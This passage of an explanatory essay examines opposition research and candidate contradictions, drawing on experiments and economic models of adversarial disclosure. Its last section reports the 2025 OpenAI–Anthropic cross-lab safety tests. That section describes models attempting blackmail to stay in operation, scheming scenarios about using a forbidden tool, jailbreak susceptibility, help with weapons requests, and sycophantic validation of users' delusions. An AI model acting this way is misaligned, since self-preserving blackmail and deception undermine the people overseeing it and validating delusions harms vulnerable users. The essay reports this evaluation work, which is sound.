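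| What respondents read | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Campaign position only | 49.0 |
| Candidate kept the position in office | 53.3 |
| Candidate dropped the position in office | 42.8 |
| Dropped it, and voters criticised the flip-flop | 46.4 |
| Dropped it, and the media criticised the flip-flop | 46.6 |
| Dropped it, and activists criticised the flip-flop | 44.9 |

Dropping the position lowered the candidate's rating by 10.5 points compared with keeping it. Criticism from voters or the media reversed about a third of that drop, although Gooch had registered a prediction in advance that it would lower the rating further. Ratings of the candidate's competence followed almost the same pattern. Gooch suggests that people may have thought the critics were piling on.

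This may be less bad for tracking groups than it looks, because Gooch's respondents all knew about the change before they heard from any critics, while real voters often learn about it from the critics. If nobody had told voters, they might have kept rating the candidate at 49.0 for the campaign promise, or at 53.3 if they assumed the candidate had kept it. A candidate whose change has been both exposed and criticised gets 46.4, roughly 3 to 7 points lower. So exposing the change still seems to hurt the candidate, although criticising it afterwards may undo some of the damage.

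The backfire needs replication. Gooch did not expect it, tested only one issue and never had a rival candidate make the criticism. If criticism from voters or the media had no effect, gaps this large would still appear by chance in about one of every 30 or 40 experiments.

### Which changes cost a candidate support

In *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?*, Doherty, Dowling and Miller (2016) invented a state representative called Mark Jones, in office since 1991 and now running for Congress. In their first experiment, some people read that he had switched sides on abortion 20 years ago, some read that he had switched last year, and some read about no switch. The old switch hurt him less than the recent one. In the second experiment, Jones changed his mind about abortion, the retirement age, nuclear power or sending troops to fight Islamic State, and how much this hurt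 him depended on the issue.

On abortion and Islamic State, people clearly preferred a Jones who had switched to their view to one who had always disagreed with them. The evidence was weaker on nuclear power and weaker still on the retirement age. But switching also annoys people who liked the old position, and people with no opinion have no reason to welcome the new one. The researchers estimated that if the public were evenly divided on abortion, switching would lower Jones's score by 0.229 units on a scale combining five ratings of him. The drop almost disappeared if 40% of the public strongly supported his new position, 40% opposed it only somewhat and the rest didn't care.

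Hale voted for a fuel tax in 2019 and now promises to repeal it. In a state where most people hate the tax, a clip of her old vote might therefore do her little harm, and drivers who saw it would also learn that she is now on their side.

Croco and Gartner (2012) argue in *Mitt Romney's flip-flopping didn't hurt him* that Barack Obama's campaign made a mistake in 2012 by calling Romney a flip-flopper, because this drew attention to his newer and more moderate positions. In their experiments on senators and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, people cared whether they agreed with a senator's current position but hardly cared how recently the senator had adopted it. Gooch points out that the public was turning against the Iraq war when researchers ran these experiments, which may have made switching less damaging than usual.

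Croco and Gartner's evidence from the 2012 election is weaker. They note that the result closely matched June projections, made before Romney moved to the centre. But much else happened between June and November, and his new positions could have won him about as many votes as the flip-flop charge lost him, which would still have made moving worthwhile. The Psychonomic Society describes mathematical models in which candidates gain by moderating after a primary even though voters dislike flip-flopping.

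Croco and Gartner accept that the same label may have hurt John Kerry more in 2004. He had changed his position on the Iraq war, which was central to that election, and had summed up the change himself by saying that he voted for $87 billion in funding before he voted against it.

Candidates can also reduce the damage by explaining themselves. In one experiment that Gooch reviews, an imaginary president promised to send troops to stop an invasion and then backed down. He lost less approval if he gave a reason.

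Repeated changes of position are harder to explain than a single one. In a December 2022 experiment, 6,957 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, read a newspaper-style report card on an imaginary candidate who had changed position either more or less often than other politicians, particularly on childcare, climate and immigration. The report card omitted the direction of the changes, so nobody could reward a move towards their own view. People rated the frequent changer about 10% lower overall and 11% lower on trust, but the candidate lost only about 2% in votes. The penalties were about the same for male and female candidates.

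People can trust a candidate less and still vote for her because they prefer her to the alternative. This is a reason for caution about every experiment that measures only ratings.

### How partisans hear the charge

Neither Gooch nor the Flemish researchers told people the candidate's party. Some of Gooch's respondents probably guessed it, since raising the asylum cap sounds like a Democratic policy. Even so, these results are a better guide to primaries, where voters choose among candidates of the same party, than to general elections.

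In *Believe It or Not?*, Fernandez-Vazquez and Theodoridis (2019) tested the role of party directly. They used the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large national survey, to show people a candidate who had changed position on the minimum wage and measure how far they believed the new position. Partisans were more convinced when their own party's candidate moved towards the respondent's own view than when the candidate moved away from it. They more readily believed the other party's candidate when that candidate moved away from their view. According to the online appendix, the direction of the move made no difference to independents.

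A rival who exposes a contradiction has most success with people who were never going to vote for the target. Suppose a Democrat who wants a higher minimum wage hears that a Republican candidate now supports one after opposing it. She will tend to doubt him, and a clip of his old speeches will confirm her doubts. If a Democratic candidate makes the same change, she will tend to believe it, and a similar clip may only show her how much the candidate's views have improved.

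Partisans may not notice contradictions on their own side. In a brain-imaging study, registered Republicans clearly identified contradictions in statements by Democratic politicians but saw very little contradiction in those by Republicans, and Democrats did the reverse.

Croco told MPR News (2024) that voters are "generally so locked in" to their party's candidate that accusations of flip-flopping are unlikely to have much effect. That is probably right for most voters in a general election, but it leaves out the few who are undecided, and it doesn't apply to primaries. Jon Bruning was competing with other Republicans when American Bridge released his raccoon remark, so party loyalty gave his supporters no reason to stay with him.

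### Does an accusation from a rival count for less?

Most political advertising has little effect. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The average effects were small whether the advertisements came from candidates or outside groups.

Within that small range, the sponsor can still matter. Earlier research had found that voters punish candidates who attack. Dowling and Wichowsky (2015), in *Attacks without Consequence?*, ran three experiments in which people saw the same attack advertisement with different sponsors. They found that a candidate could do better by leaving the attack to a party, and better still by leaving it to an outside group. This gives campaigns a reason besides the law to let a super PAC publish the clip.

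The group's advantage seems to depend partly on voters not knowing who is behind it. In an experiment in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, people who saw an attack from an unfamiliar group and then learned who its donors were became more supportive of the candidate under attack. In another experiment, a group's attack was no more effective than a candidate's own once the group's donors were disclosed. Groups funded by small donors did no better than groups funded by large ones.

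This is some evidence that people discount an accusation once they know who has an interest in it. But these experiments compare interested parties with each other, not with a neutral source, and they don't test accusations of contradiction in particular. Gooch's experiment included critics from the media, whom many journalists would consider neutral, and their criticism helped the candidate. Gooch notes that Americans have very negative views of the media, so a source may need to seem neutral to the voter, whatever its actual interests.

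Viewers of an attack advertisement usually have to trust its narrator, but a tracker's recording lets them hear the candidate. Who sponsored the recording should therefore matter less, though nobody seems to have tested this. Many voters also never learn that a tracker made it. If a local station broadcasts Hale's two promises on the water bill, its viewers will probably judge the story by what they think of the station.

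### Telling different audiences different things

Apparently, no published experiment has shown voters both statements in a contradiction like Hale's. In the study of senators' letters on immigration, each member of the public read only one reply, so nobody could compare it with what the senator had told the other side. The closest evidence comes from research on targeted appeals and on ambiguity.

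Hersh and Schaffner (2011), in *When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, tested how voters react to a message meant for somebody else. They told 2,500 people about a congressional candidate who promised to work hard for the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. They then asked how likely people would be to vote for him, from 0 to 100. The middle-class promise scored near the midpoint, and most of the narrower promises scored about 30. These promises mostly didn't raise his score among the groups he named, and they tended to lower it among everyone else. The main exception was a Republican's appeal to religious conservatives, which born-again Christians liked.

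In a later version of the research, non-Latinos who saw the appeal to Latinos rated Williams about 25 points lower than those who saw the middle-class promise, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note*. This suggests that a recording can hurt a candidate by letting outsiders hear a promise to a particular group, even if the candidate never promised anyone else the opposite. Some of the damage from a clip like Hale's would therefore have nothing to do with her inconsistency, because city voters might dislike hearing her court ranchers.

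Research on ambiguity is more divided. Cahill and Stone (2018) count giving different audiences different positions as one form of ambiguity, along with silence and vague goals. They measured the ambiguity of 2010 House candidates by how much political experts disagreed about where each stood between left and right. Voters rated the more ambiguous candidate lower on honesty and integrity. A Republican's chance of getting a person's vote was about four percentage points lower at the highest level of ambiguity than at the lowest.

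Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) reached a different conclusion in experiments that randomly varied how precisely candidates stated their positions. In a nationally representative sample, ambiguity did not put voters off on average, and may have attracted them. When voters didn't know the candidates' parties, it appealed particularly to people who didn't mind risk or were unsure of their own views. Random assignment makes this the stronger evidence about ambiguity. In real elections, experts may disagree about a candidate because she is obscure or runs a poor campaign, either of which could also cost her votes. However, Cahill and Stone studied real candidates with party labels. Neither study isolates candidates who make incompatible promises to two audiences.

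A YouGov survey experiment in the summer of 2024 came closer. It showed 4,277 American adults an imaginary candidate from their own party who made a clear, vague or ambivalent statement about tax breaks for large companies. In the ambivalent version, he promised both to oppose "unfair" tax breaks and to support tax incentives. Even when he later voted the way respondents wanted, they rated him slightly lower than if he had been vague (6.33 out of 10, compared with 6.74). When he voted against their wishes, they liked him no less if he had been ambivalent than if he had been vague.

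Vagueness also helped him. Respondents rated him 4.36 if he broke a clear promise, but 4.89 if he cast the same unwelcome vote after a vague statement. A candidate who fears trackers therefore has a good reason to say less rather than say the same thing to everyone.

The many experiments on changes of position over time are probably a good guide to how partisanship would affect reactions to Hale's two promises, since people who excuse their own party's candidate for changing her mind will find excuses for this as well. The experiments probably understate the loss of trust, because time softens the penalty for a change of position and Hale made her promises two days apart. Voters who like a politician's new position can forgive her for the old one because they know where she now stands. After hearing both of Hale's promises, neither ranchers nor conservationists would know how she planned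 to vote.

Each group might still believe the promise it preferred and assume she had lied to the other group. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing people the same pair of clips, labeled on screen with different dates and audiences.

### Did one recording decide the Virginia Senate race?

Jim Webb beat George Allen in 2006 by about 9,300 votes out of roughly 2.4 million, a margin of 0.4 percentage points. If about 4,700 of Webb's voters had chosen Allen instead, Allen would have won. So the "macaca" video could have decided the race even if it changed the minds of only one voter in 500.

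The margin was so small that other things that hurt Allen could also have decided the race. The Iraq war and President Bush were unpopular, and Democrats gained six Senate seats that year. Webb was a Vietnam veteran who had opposed invading Iraq. The growing suburbs of northern Virginia were moving towards the Democrats, who had won the previous two elections for governor. An independent candidate also took about 26,000 votes, nearly three times the margin.

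The video may have contributed to some of Allen's other problems. In September several former college football teammates alleged that he had used racial slurs, which he denied. Reporters might have taken less interest in these allegations if the video hadn't already raised the question.

Allen would therefore quite likely have won without the video, but he might also have won if the president had been more popular. Nobody can tell from the result how many votes the video moved, and even a precise count would measure the effect of a gaffe rather than a contradiction.

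Famous cases also make recordings seem to decide elections more often than they do, because people remember the candidates who lost. Ed Rendell and Amy Klobuchar both won despite embarrassing footage from trackers. A recording that moves one voter in 500 will change very few results. But candidates can't know in advance whether their race will be that close, so they may fear trackers more than the average effect on votes justifies.

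## When does rivalry between interested parties bring out the truth?

Economists study this question with persuasion games, which are models in which an interested party supplies evidence to a decision-maker. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, laid the groundwork for them. The interested party can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, so these models are of little use for understanding deepfakes. They are much better suited to a group that can defend each of its statements as true but leaves out half of a voting record.

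### Ten facts about one candidate

Suppose Hale spoke at ten events this year and made one statement at each that voters would care about. The ten statements matter equally, but seven help her and three damage her. At a town hall, she admitted that she hadn't read a bill before voting for it. At a donor's house, she promised to weaken a pollution rule. At a ranchers' dinner, she promised to vote against a water bill that she supports in public. Her staff recorded all ten events.

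If only Hale speaks, she will publish the seven helpful recordings. A trusting voter, who counts only what he hears, will think her record is 7–0. A sceptical voter who knows she has ten recordings will conclude that the other three are damaging, because she would have released any that helped her. He will put her record at 7–3 even though nobody has accused her of anything.

Economists call this unravelling. Voters can even learn from it how bad the hidden facts are. Suppose instead that the three damaging facts would lower Hale's poll rating by 1, 2 and 10 points, and that no fact could lower it by more than 10. The sceptic assumes the worst about anything Hale hides, so she would lose 30 points by hiding all three. If she admits the two smaller ones, she loses only 13. She gains nothing by hiding the last one, because the sceptic has already guessed how bad it is.

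This is why Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition may be unnecessary. In their model, one or more interested parties give checkable information to a decision maker. One biased source can be enough if she knows what information exists and what each party wants, and treats silence as bad news. But few voters know how many events Hale attended, let alone which ones her staff recorded. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the decision maker is trusting or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough to reveal all the information, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each then wants to publish what the other wants to hide.

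If a rival has his own recordings of all ten events and publishes the three that damage Hale, the trusting voter gets to 7–3 by simple addition, without needing to know how many recordings exist or why anyone would hold one back. The best theoretical argument for trackers is that they let ordinary voters learn what only a very suspicious voter could otherwise work out.

But suppose the donor and the ranchers ban cameras, and Hale's staff don't record those events either. The rival can now prove only the town hall remark, so the trusting voter's tally is 7–1. The sceptic can't infer much from Hale's silence, because she would have no recording to publish even if both events had gone well. He might judge the closed events by the eight open ones, one of which went badly, but that would mislead him if candidates tend to close the events where they plan to say something different.

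A rival may even make the voter's mistake worse in this case. If the voter believes trackers follow Hale everywhere, he will take their silence as a sign that there is nothing else to find.

A shared fault can also keep a rival quiet. Suppose that all ten events are open again, but that the rival has made the same promise to the same donor as Hale, and she can prove it. If the rival exposes Hale's promise, she will expose his, so he publishes only the other two damaging facts. The trusting voter's tally is then 7–2. A sceptic who knows that Hale has ten recordings still reaches 7–3 but doesn't learn what the third damaging fact is.

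| Situation | What voters hear | Trusting voter's tally | Sceptical voter's tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Hale speaks | 7 helpful facts | 7–0 | 7–3 |
| A rival speaks too | 7 helpful, 3 damaging | 7–3 | 7–3 |
| Two damaging events are closed | 7 helpful, 1 damaging | 7–1 | 7–1, with two unknown |
| The rival shares one fault | 7 helpful, 2 damaging | 7–2 | 7–3 |

The rival's silence in the last case depends on the two faults being about equally serious and equally easy to prove. If he would gain 4 points by exposing Hale and lose 4 from her reply, he has no reason to start. If his own promise was so vague that he would lose only 1 point from her reply, he comes out 3 points ahead and will probably speak.

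A voter choosing between these two candidates loses little from their silence, because a fault they share equally doesn't make either of them the better choice. He loses far more if a third candidate has made no such promise. He also loses the chance to press the winner to keep the pollution rule.

### Two partisans or one neutral investigator?

Voters could instead rely on someone with no stake in the race. Shin (1996), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who investigates a dispute himself with one who listens to the two opposing parties, and found that listening was strictly better, even if the arbitrator was on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the arbitrator's ability to decide which party should bear the burden of proof.

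In a simplified version, a judge thinks it equally likely that Hale did or did not promise the ranchers to oppose the water bill. Her rival has an 80% chance of getting proof of what she said, and Hale has a 40% chance. Each shows the proof only if it helps their own case. If neither shows any, the judge should find for Hale, because the rival would probably have had proof if she had made the promise. The judge is then wrong only when Hale made the promise and the rival failed to get proof, which happens 10% of the time.

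A neutral investigator with a 60% chance of finding proof, the average of the two, would have to guess in the other 40% of cases. Half of these guesses would be wrong, so the investigator would be wrong in 20% of all cases.

The judge's advantage depends on knowing which side is better informed. Suppose the ranchers' dinner was closed and the rival had only a 10% chance of getting proof, but the judge still treated his silence as evidence that Hale was innocent. The judge would be wrong 45% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Rivals can therefore do better than a neutral investigator when everyone knows how much they could see, but much worse when people overestimate it.

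Another argument for partisans, from Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999), is that they can be cheaper to motivate. Suppose an editor has to endorse Hale, oppose her or stay neutral. She will endorse Hale if she sees only favourable evidence, oppose her if she sees only unfavourable evidence, and stay neutral if she sees both or neither. Looking for either kind of evidence costs a researcher $100 worth of effort and succeeds half the time. The editor can't tell how hard anyone has looked, so she can base pay only on her final decision.

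The editor could hire two advocates and pay one $400 if she endorses Hale and the other $400 if she opposes Hale. When both look for evidence, each gets the decision he wants a quarter of the time, so he earns an average of $100, which just covers his effort. An advocate who doesn't look for evidence never gets paid. The editor gets both searches for an average of $200.

Now suppose she hires one neutral researcher to look for both favourable and unfavourable evidence. If he does both searches, she will endorse Hale a quarter of the time, oppose Hale a quarter of the time and stay neutral otherwise. If he looks only for favourable evidence, she will endorse Hale half the time, and if he looks only for unfavourable evidence, she will oppose Hale half the time. In either case she will otherwise stay neutral. Whatever she pays him for each decision, at least one of the single searches will earn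 him as much on average as doing both. A single search also takes half the effort, so he has no reason to do both.

*Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the theory to contracts in which an editor pays researchers for what they discover, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial researchers. But American politics has no editor who hires both sides. Each party's donors pay for its researchers, and nobody makes sure that the two teams are equally good.

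Partisans also tend to present their most extreme evidence. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, modelled a court that compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, and a neutral investigator who averages a sample. The parties know more, but the investigator has no bias, and neither system is always better. In Hale's case, a voter who hears only the best and worst facts about her would think her record was evenly balanced. A neutral investigator who picked facts at random would be more likely to notice that most of them help her.

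### Faults that only an opponent will reveal

A candidate can easily show voters her education, experience and policies, but proving that she has never taken a bribe is much harder, because she would have to rule out every possible bribe. Polborn and Yi (2004) built the model in *A rational choice model of informative positive and negative campaigning* around this difference. In the model, each of two candidates has some qualities that she can demonstrate herself and others, such as integrity, that only her opponent can credibly reveal. The candidates know everything about each other and can't lie. A single decisive voter wants the candidate with the higher total quality.

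If the voter is unsure only about Hale's integrity, unravelling happens in reverse. Suppose integrity scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the rival reveals Hale's score only if it is below 60. The voter will take silence to mean that she scores between 60 and 100, or 80 on average. But a rival who knows she scores 65 would rather reveal that than let the voter assume 80. The same argument applies to any cutoff, so the rival ends up revealing every score.

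Voters have limited attention, however, so Polborn and Yi let each candidate send only one message. He can promote himself or attack his opponent. When all scores are equally likely, he attacks if

(best possible integrity − opponent's integrity) > (his own demonstrable quality − worst possible quality).

Suppose Hale's rival scores 40 out of 100 on the qualities he can demonstrate. If Hale's integrity is 30, she falls 70 points short of perfect, more than his 40, so he attacks her. If her integrity is 80, she falls only 20 points short, so he talks about himself.

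The voter can also learn from the rival's choice. If he promotes himself, she can tell that Hale's integrity is at least 60, since the rival would have attacked anything lower, but she can't tell whether it is 60 or 100. If he attacks and reveals a 30, she can tell that his own qualities score less than 70, and she will guess 35. This might help explain why attacks tend to hurt the attacker. Polborn and Yi cite a review in which 19 studies found that people liked a candidate less after he sponsored an attack and only three found that they liked him more. Voters may dislike attacks and still make better choices because candidates can use them.

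Polborn and Yi calculated the winner's average quality with attacks, without attacks and with a fully informed voter. Even a coin toss would elect a candidate of average quality, so the table uses their figures to show what share of the possible improvement over a coin toss the voter gets.

| Range of integrity compared with demonstrable qualities | No attacks allowed | Attacks allowed |
|---|---|---|
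| Half as large | 90% | 92% |
| Equal | 71% | 86% |
| Twice as large | 45% | 92% |
| Five times as large | 20% | 98% |

Attacks make a large difference only when candidates can't demonstrate most of what matters. But candidates choose their messages to win rather than to inform. In the "equal" row, a planner who sent the same number of attacks at better moments could raise the 86% to 94%.

These results depend heavily on the race having only two candidates. With three, exposing one helps both of the others, but only the attacker uses up his single message. Each therefore has a reason to promote himself and hope that somebody else will attack. Polborn and Yi did not model this formally, but they expect voters in crowded races to hear too little about candidates' faults. This incentive may also help explain why attacks often come late in a primary, after some candidates have dropped out.

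Attacks can also keep voters from looking at the attacker. In the model in *Campaign Rhetoric and the Hide-&-Seek Game* (Bhattacharya, 2016), if one candidate promotes herself while the other attacks her, the public debate is about her, and voters learn how good she is. A weak rival may therefore attack Hale just to avoid a discussion of himself. Voters would still know little about him, even if every fact he published were true.

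### Messages for particular voters

The models above assume that everyone hears the same messages. In *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning*, Schipper and Woo let candidates send different messages to different voters, so their model comes closest to what trackers try to catch. Candidates can be vague or leave out an issue, but they can't make false statements. Some voters don't know where the candidates stand on an issue, and others haven't thought about the issue.

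Schipper and Woo found that targeting can help. If voters reason well enough, elections turn out as they would if voters were aware of every issue and knew every candidate's position. A rancher who worries about the water bill and hears only vague remarks from Hale can infer, without a rival's help, that she doesn't want to tell him her position. But if he has never heard of the bill, he can't infer anything from her silence, and a competing candidate has to bring it up. Targeting lets that candidate reach the voters who would care about it.

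This optimistic result can fail if candidates can't target their messages or voters don't draw these inferences. Negative campaigning then becomes useful because a rival can tell voters directly what they would otherwise have to work out. This holds at least in the version of the model where the candidate with a majority wins.

Many real voters probably need this help. If people can miss a position a senator states outright in a letter, they will probably miss one they have to infer from silence.

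Hale's two promises about the water bill are a harder problem because she can't keep both. Schipper and Woo assume that candidates don't make false statements, so their model doesn't show what would happen if a candidate lied to one audience. A rival who has both recordings can prove that Hale made both promises, but not which one she meant.

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker can make it freely and isn't bound by it. Campaign promises seem to fit this description, but voters can still learn something from them. Kartik and Van Weelden (2017), in *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections*, modelled a politician who may or may not share the voter's policy preferences and who wants to look as if she does. Once in office, she may make bad decisions to protect that reputation. If this harms the voter enough, he does better with someone who openly disagrees with him, which gives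 some candidates a reason to admit disagreement.

It also suggests why exposing a contradiction can hurt a candidate even with an audience that liked her promise. Once the conservationists suspect that Hale will vote whichever way looks best at the time, some might prefer an honest opponent of the bill.

### The conditions for useful rivalry

The ten-fact example and the models point to five conditions:

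- The rivals must have opposed interests in the particular fact, and exposing it must be worth the cost to at least one of them. Candidates who are competing for the same seat may still both want to hide a promise to the same donor.
- Other people must be able to check the evidence. If they can't, a rival can invent damaging facts as easily as he can find them, and silence no longer shows that there was nothing to report.
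- The rival must have access to the places where faults occur, and the audience must know how much access he had.
- The two sides need comparable resources. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that adversarial trials can deliver a given level of justice at lower social cost, but that each side's wealth limits what it can investigate. The result can be large inequalities.
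- The adjudicator must hear both sides and give them enough attention. A voter who hears only from Hale's rival would think her record was 0–3, which is further from the truth than the 7–0 he would get from Hale alone.

Some of these conditions can partly make up for others. A sceptical voter who knows what evidence exists can learn a lot without any rival, so he does not need the first condition. A neutral reporter can publish a fault that both candidates share. A group with money can hire more trackers, and a group with few staff can concentrate on the most important events.

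Lack of access is much harder to make up for. Scepticism and money can't recover the words of an unrecorded speech unless someone who was there is willing to talk. Polborn and Yi avoid the problem by assuming that candidates already know everything about each other. That is reasonable for studying what candidates choose to publish, but it means their results can't show how much trackers would find.

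Rivals can have comparable resources without equal budgets. Hale needs enough staff to find the full recording if her rival cuts a sentence out of it, and the rival needs enough to attend the events where she is likely to say something new. If only one side has enough staff, adding a competitor could leave a trusting voter worse informed.

### Short sellers and company fraud

The stock market also offers a test of these ideas, because short sellers act as adversarial auditors of companies. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back later at a lower price, so one who discovers that a company is faking its accounts can profit when everyone else finds out. However, short sellers usually have to work from public information.

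Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, studied companies that had misrepresented their financial statements. They found that short selling beyond the level expected for a company (abnormal short interest) rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and rose more when the misconduct was severe. Companies with more short selling also tended to be found out sooner.

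Short sellers were trying to make money for themselves, but they seem to have helped other investors too. Misstated earnings push up a company's share price, and Karpoff and Lou found that short selling reduced this inflation, so people who bought the shares before the fraud was revealed overpaid by less.

This is good evidence that people who profit from bad news can spot real faults early, but weaker evidence that they lead anyone else to find them. Some frauds may simply be easier to detect, and short sellers and regulators would both notice those frauds sooner even if neither paid attention to the other.

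The study also can't show how often short sellers are wrong about a company, because it starts with companies that had misstated their accounts. In an invented example, 20 out of 1,000 companies are faking their accounts. Short sellers bet heavily against 15 of them, but also against 49 (5%) of the 980 honest companies. They would have caught three-quarters of the frauds, but fewer than one in four of their targets would be guilty, so a high detection rate doesn't make an accusation reliable.

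Short sellers can also profit from false alarms. Suppose one of them sells 10,000 borrowed shares at $50 and then publishes a frightening but false report. If the price drops to $42 and she buys the shares back that afternoon, she makes $80,000 before costs. She keeps that profit even if the price recovers the following week.

Short sellers may not need to publish a report to push a share price down. In *The Long and Short of It*, Blocher, Engelberg and Reed (2010) presented evidence that short sellers manipulated share prices at the end of the year. A fund that has bet against a company looks more successful if the shares close the year at a low price. This is different from falsely accusing a company of fraud, but it shows that short sellers can have reasons to push a price down that are unrelated to the truth about the company.

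An accuser has a much stronger reason to check her evidence first if she has to wait a long time for her profit. Someone who holds a bet against an honest company for 19 months will probably lose money if the business does well, while someone who can cash in the same afternoon needs to be believed for only a few hours. Similarly, a campaign that releases a misleading clip two days before an election needs voters to believe it only until they vote.

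Short sellers also need less inside access than trackers do. They rarely see a company's internal books, but fraud can leave traces in published accounts, such as profits that never turn into cash. An investor who understands accounting can find these. Hale's promise to the ranchers leaves no such trace until she votes on the water bill, and by then she may already have won the election.

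## What has happened when AI labs tested each other's models?

An AI company can examine a rival's model more easily than a tracker can follow a candidate, because it can buy access, ask thousands of questions and keep every answer. But in the best-known case so far, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, agreed to test each other's models. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models in June and July 2025, and they published the results on 27 August.

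In this cross-lab evaluation, OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that then powered ChatGPT. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

OpenAI (2025) ran its tests through Anthropic's public API (application programming interface), which lets software send questions directly to a model. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards, because filters that block dangerous questions would have interfered with the tests. A hostile tester could not have expected that help. But all the models were already on sale, so neither company examined a rival's product before release.

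### What OpenAI found

OpenAI ran tests in four areas and compared the Claude models with its own.

| Area | What OpenAI tested | How the models compared |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model sticks to its developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | Claude matched or slightly beat o3 |
| Jailbreaking | Whether tricks can get a model to break its rules | o3 and o4-mini did better than Claude |
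| Hallucination | Whether a model invents facts when it can't look them up | Claude often refused to answer, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes |
| Scheming | Whether a model deceives or sabotages under pressure | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |

The most striking result was that the Claude models, with web search switched off, refused to answer as many as 70% of questions. On one set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones, but o3 attempted far more questions.

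Suppose one model answers 30 questions out of 100, another answers 90, and each gets half of its answers right. The first makes 15 mistakes and the second makes 45, but the second also gives three times as many correct answers. Each company could advertise whichever measure made its own model look better, but OpenAI discussed both mistakes and correct answers.

For the scheming tests, OpenAI put the models in 13 invented situations and ran each situation 100 times. In one, an AI agent has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then discovers that the tool would produce a much better result. Some models did much worse than others, but OpenAI found almost no overall difference between the two companies' models.

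### What Anthropic found

Anthropic relied heavily on AI agents built from Claude, which held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. According to an unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 and the Claude models were far more reluctant than OpenAI's other three models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini often complied after little more than a direct request. In other artificial scenarios, every model from both companies would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if it had a clear opportunity and a strong enough incentive.

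Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, meaning that o3 behaved more as a developer would want.

Claude models did much of the summarising and scoring, which could have biased the results towards Claude. Anthropic's technical set-up may also have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Neither problem can explain why o3 beat Opus 4, so that result is more convincing than the poor results for o4-mini.

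### Agreeing with deluded users

Anthropic also tested for sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear. It found some sycophancy in every model except o3, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

In the most worrying cases, models validated simulated users' delusions, some of which were paranoid. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often, usually after resisting at first. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are listening to him through his smoke alarm. The chatbot might first suggest that he talk to a doctor, but 40 messages later it might help him work out which neighbour is in charge. It would score well on a test that stopped after its first answer.

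Anthropic's results show models going along with a user's false belief. This resembles a candidate adjusting her message to her audience, but the results don't show a model telling two people incompatible things. To prove that a model does this, a tester would also need a conversation in which the same model told the man's sister that nobody was listening.

The subject was already urgent for OpenAI. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), the parents of a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 had sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had confirmed his suicidal thoughts.

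OpenAI said that it was already making a major effort to reduce sycophancy, and that it had released its first public evaluations of the problem when it launched GPT-5 in early August. Anthropic therefore seems to have tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for a fault on which OpenAI had not yet published results. OpenAI also said that GPT-5 was substantially better, but Anthropic had not tested that model, so its results don't show whether this is true.

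Other researchers later found some support for OpenAI's claim. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reported that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, though even updated models still behaved badly fairly often. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) sorted five models into a safer and a riskier group by how they responded to delusional beliefs as a conversation grew longer. The safer models, GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5, tended to intervene more firmly over time, while GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to get worse.

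Both companies therefore seem to have made progress on a fault that Anthropic found in their 2025 models, although there is no evidence that the joint tests caused this. They have released several newer generations since, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to the models people use now. Results can also go out of date even if the model's name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* describes a complete reversal in behaviour between tests of the same API endpoint two months apart.

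### How each company handled bad news about itself

Both companies published results that were unfavorable to their own models. Anthropic reported that a competitor's model was better aligned than Opus 4, and that Opus 4 was among the models most prone to validating delusions. OpenAI reported that o4-mini did worst on the short factual questions, and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak than the Claude models.

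OpenAI also corrected an error that had worked in its favour, which an opposition researcher would have had little reason to look for. In one jailbreaking test, a landlord who despised babies, old people and disabled people asked how to hide this from prospective tenants. Opus 4 answered with lawful ways to screen tenants and a reminder about the Fair Housing Act. OpenAI's automated grader marked this as a failure, apparently because Opus 4 hadn't refused outright. After reading a large selection of such answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models on that test.

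OpenAI responded more defensively to the findings about its own models. It said the findings "generally align with our own active research priorities" and then wrote mostly about improvements in GPT-5. Abdul El-Sayed's campaign similarly said that his old podcasts didn't reflect his current beliefs. Anyone with access to GPT-5 could check OpenAI's answer, unlike the campaign's, by running similar tests on the model.

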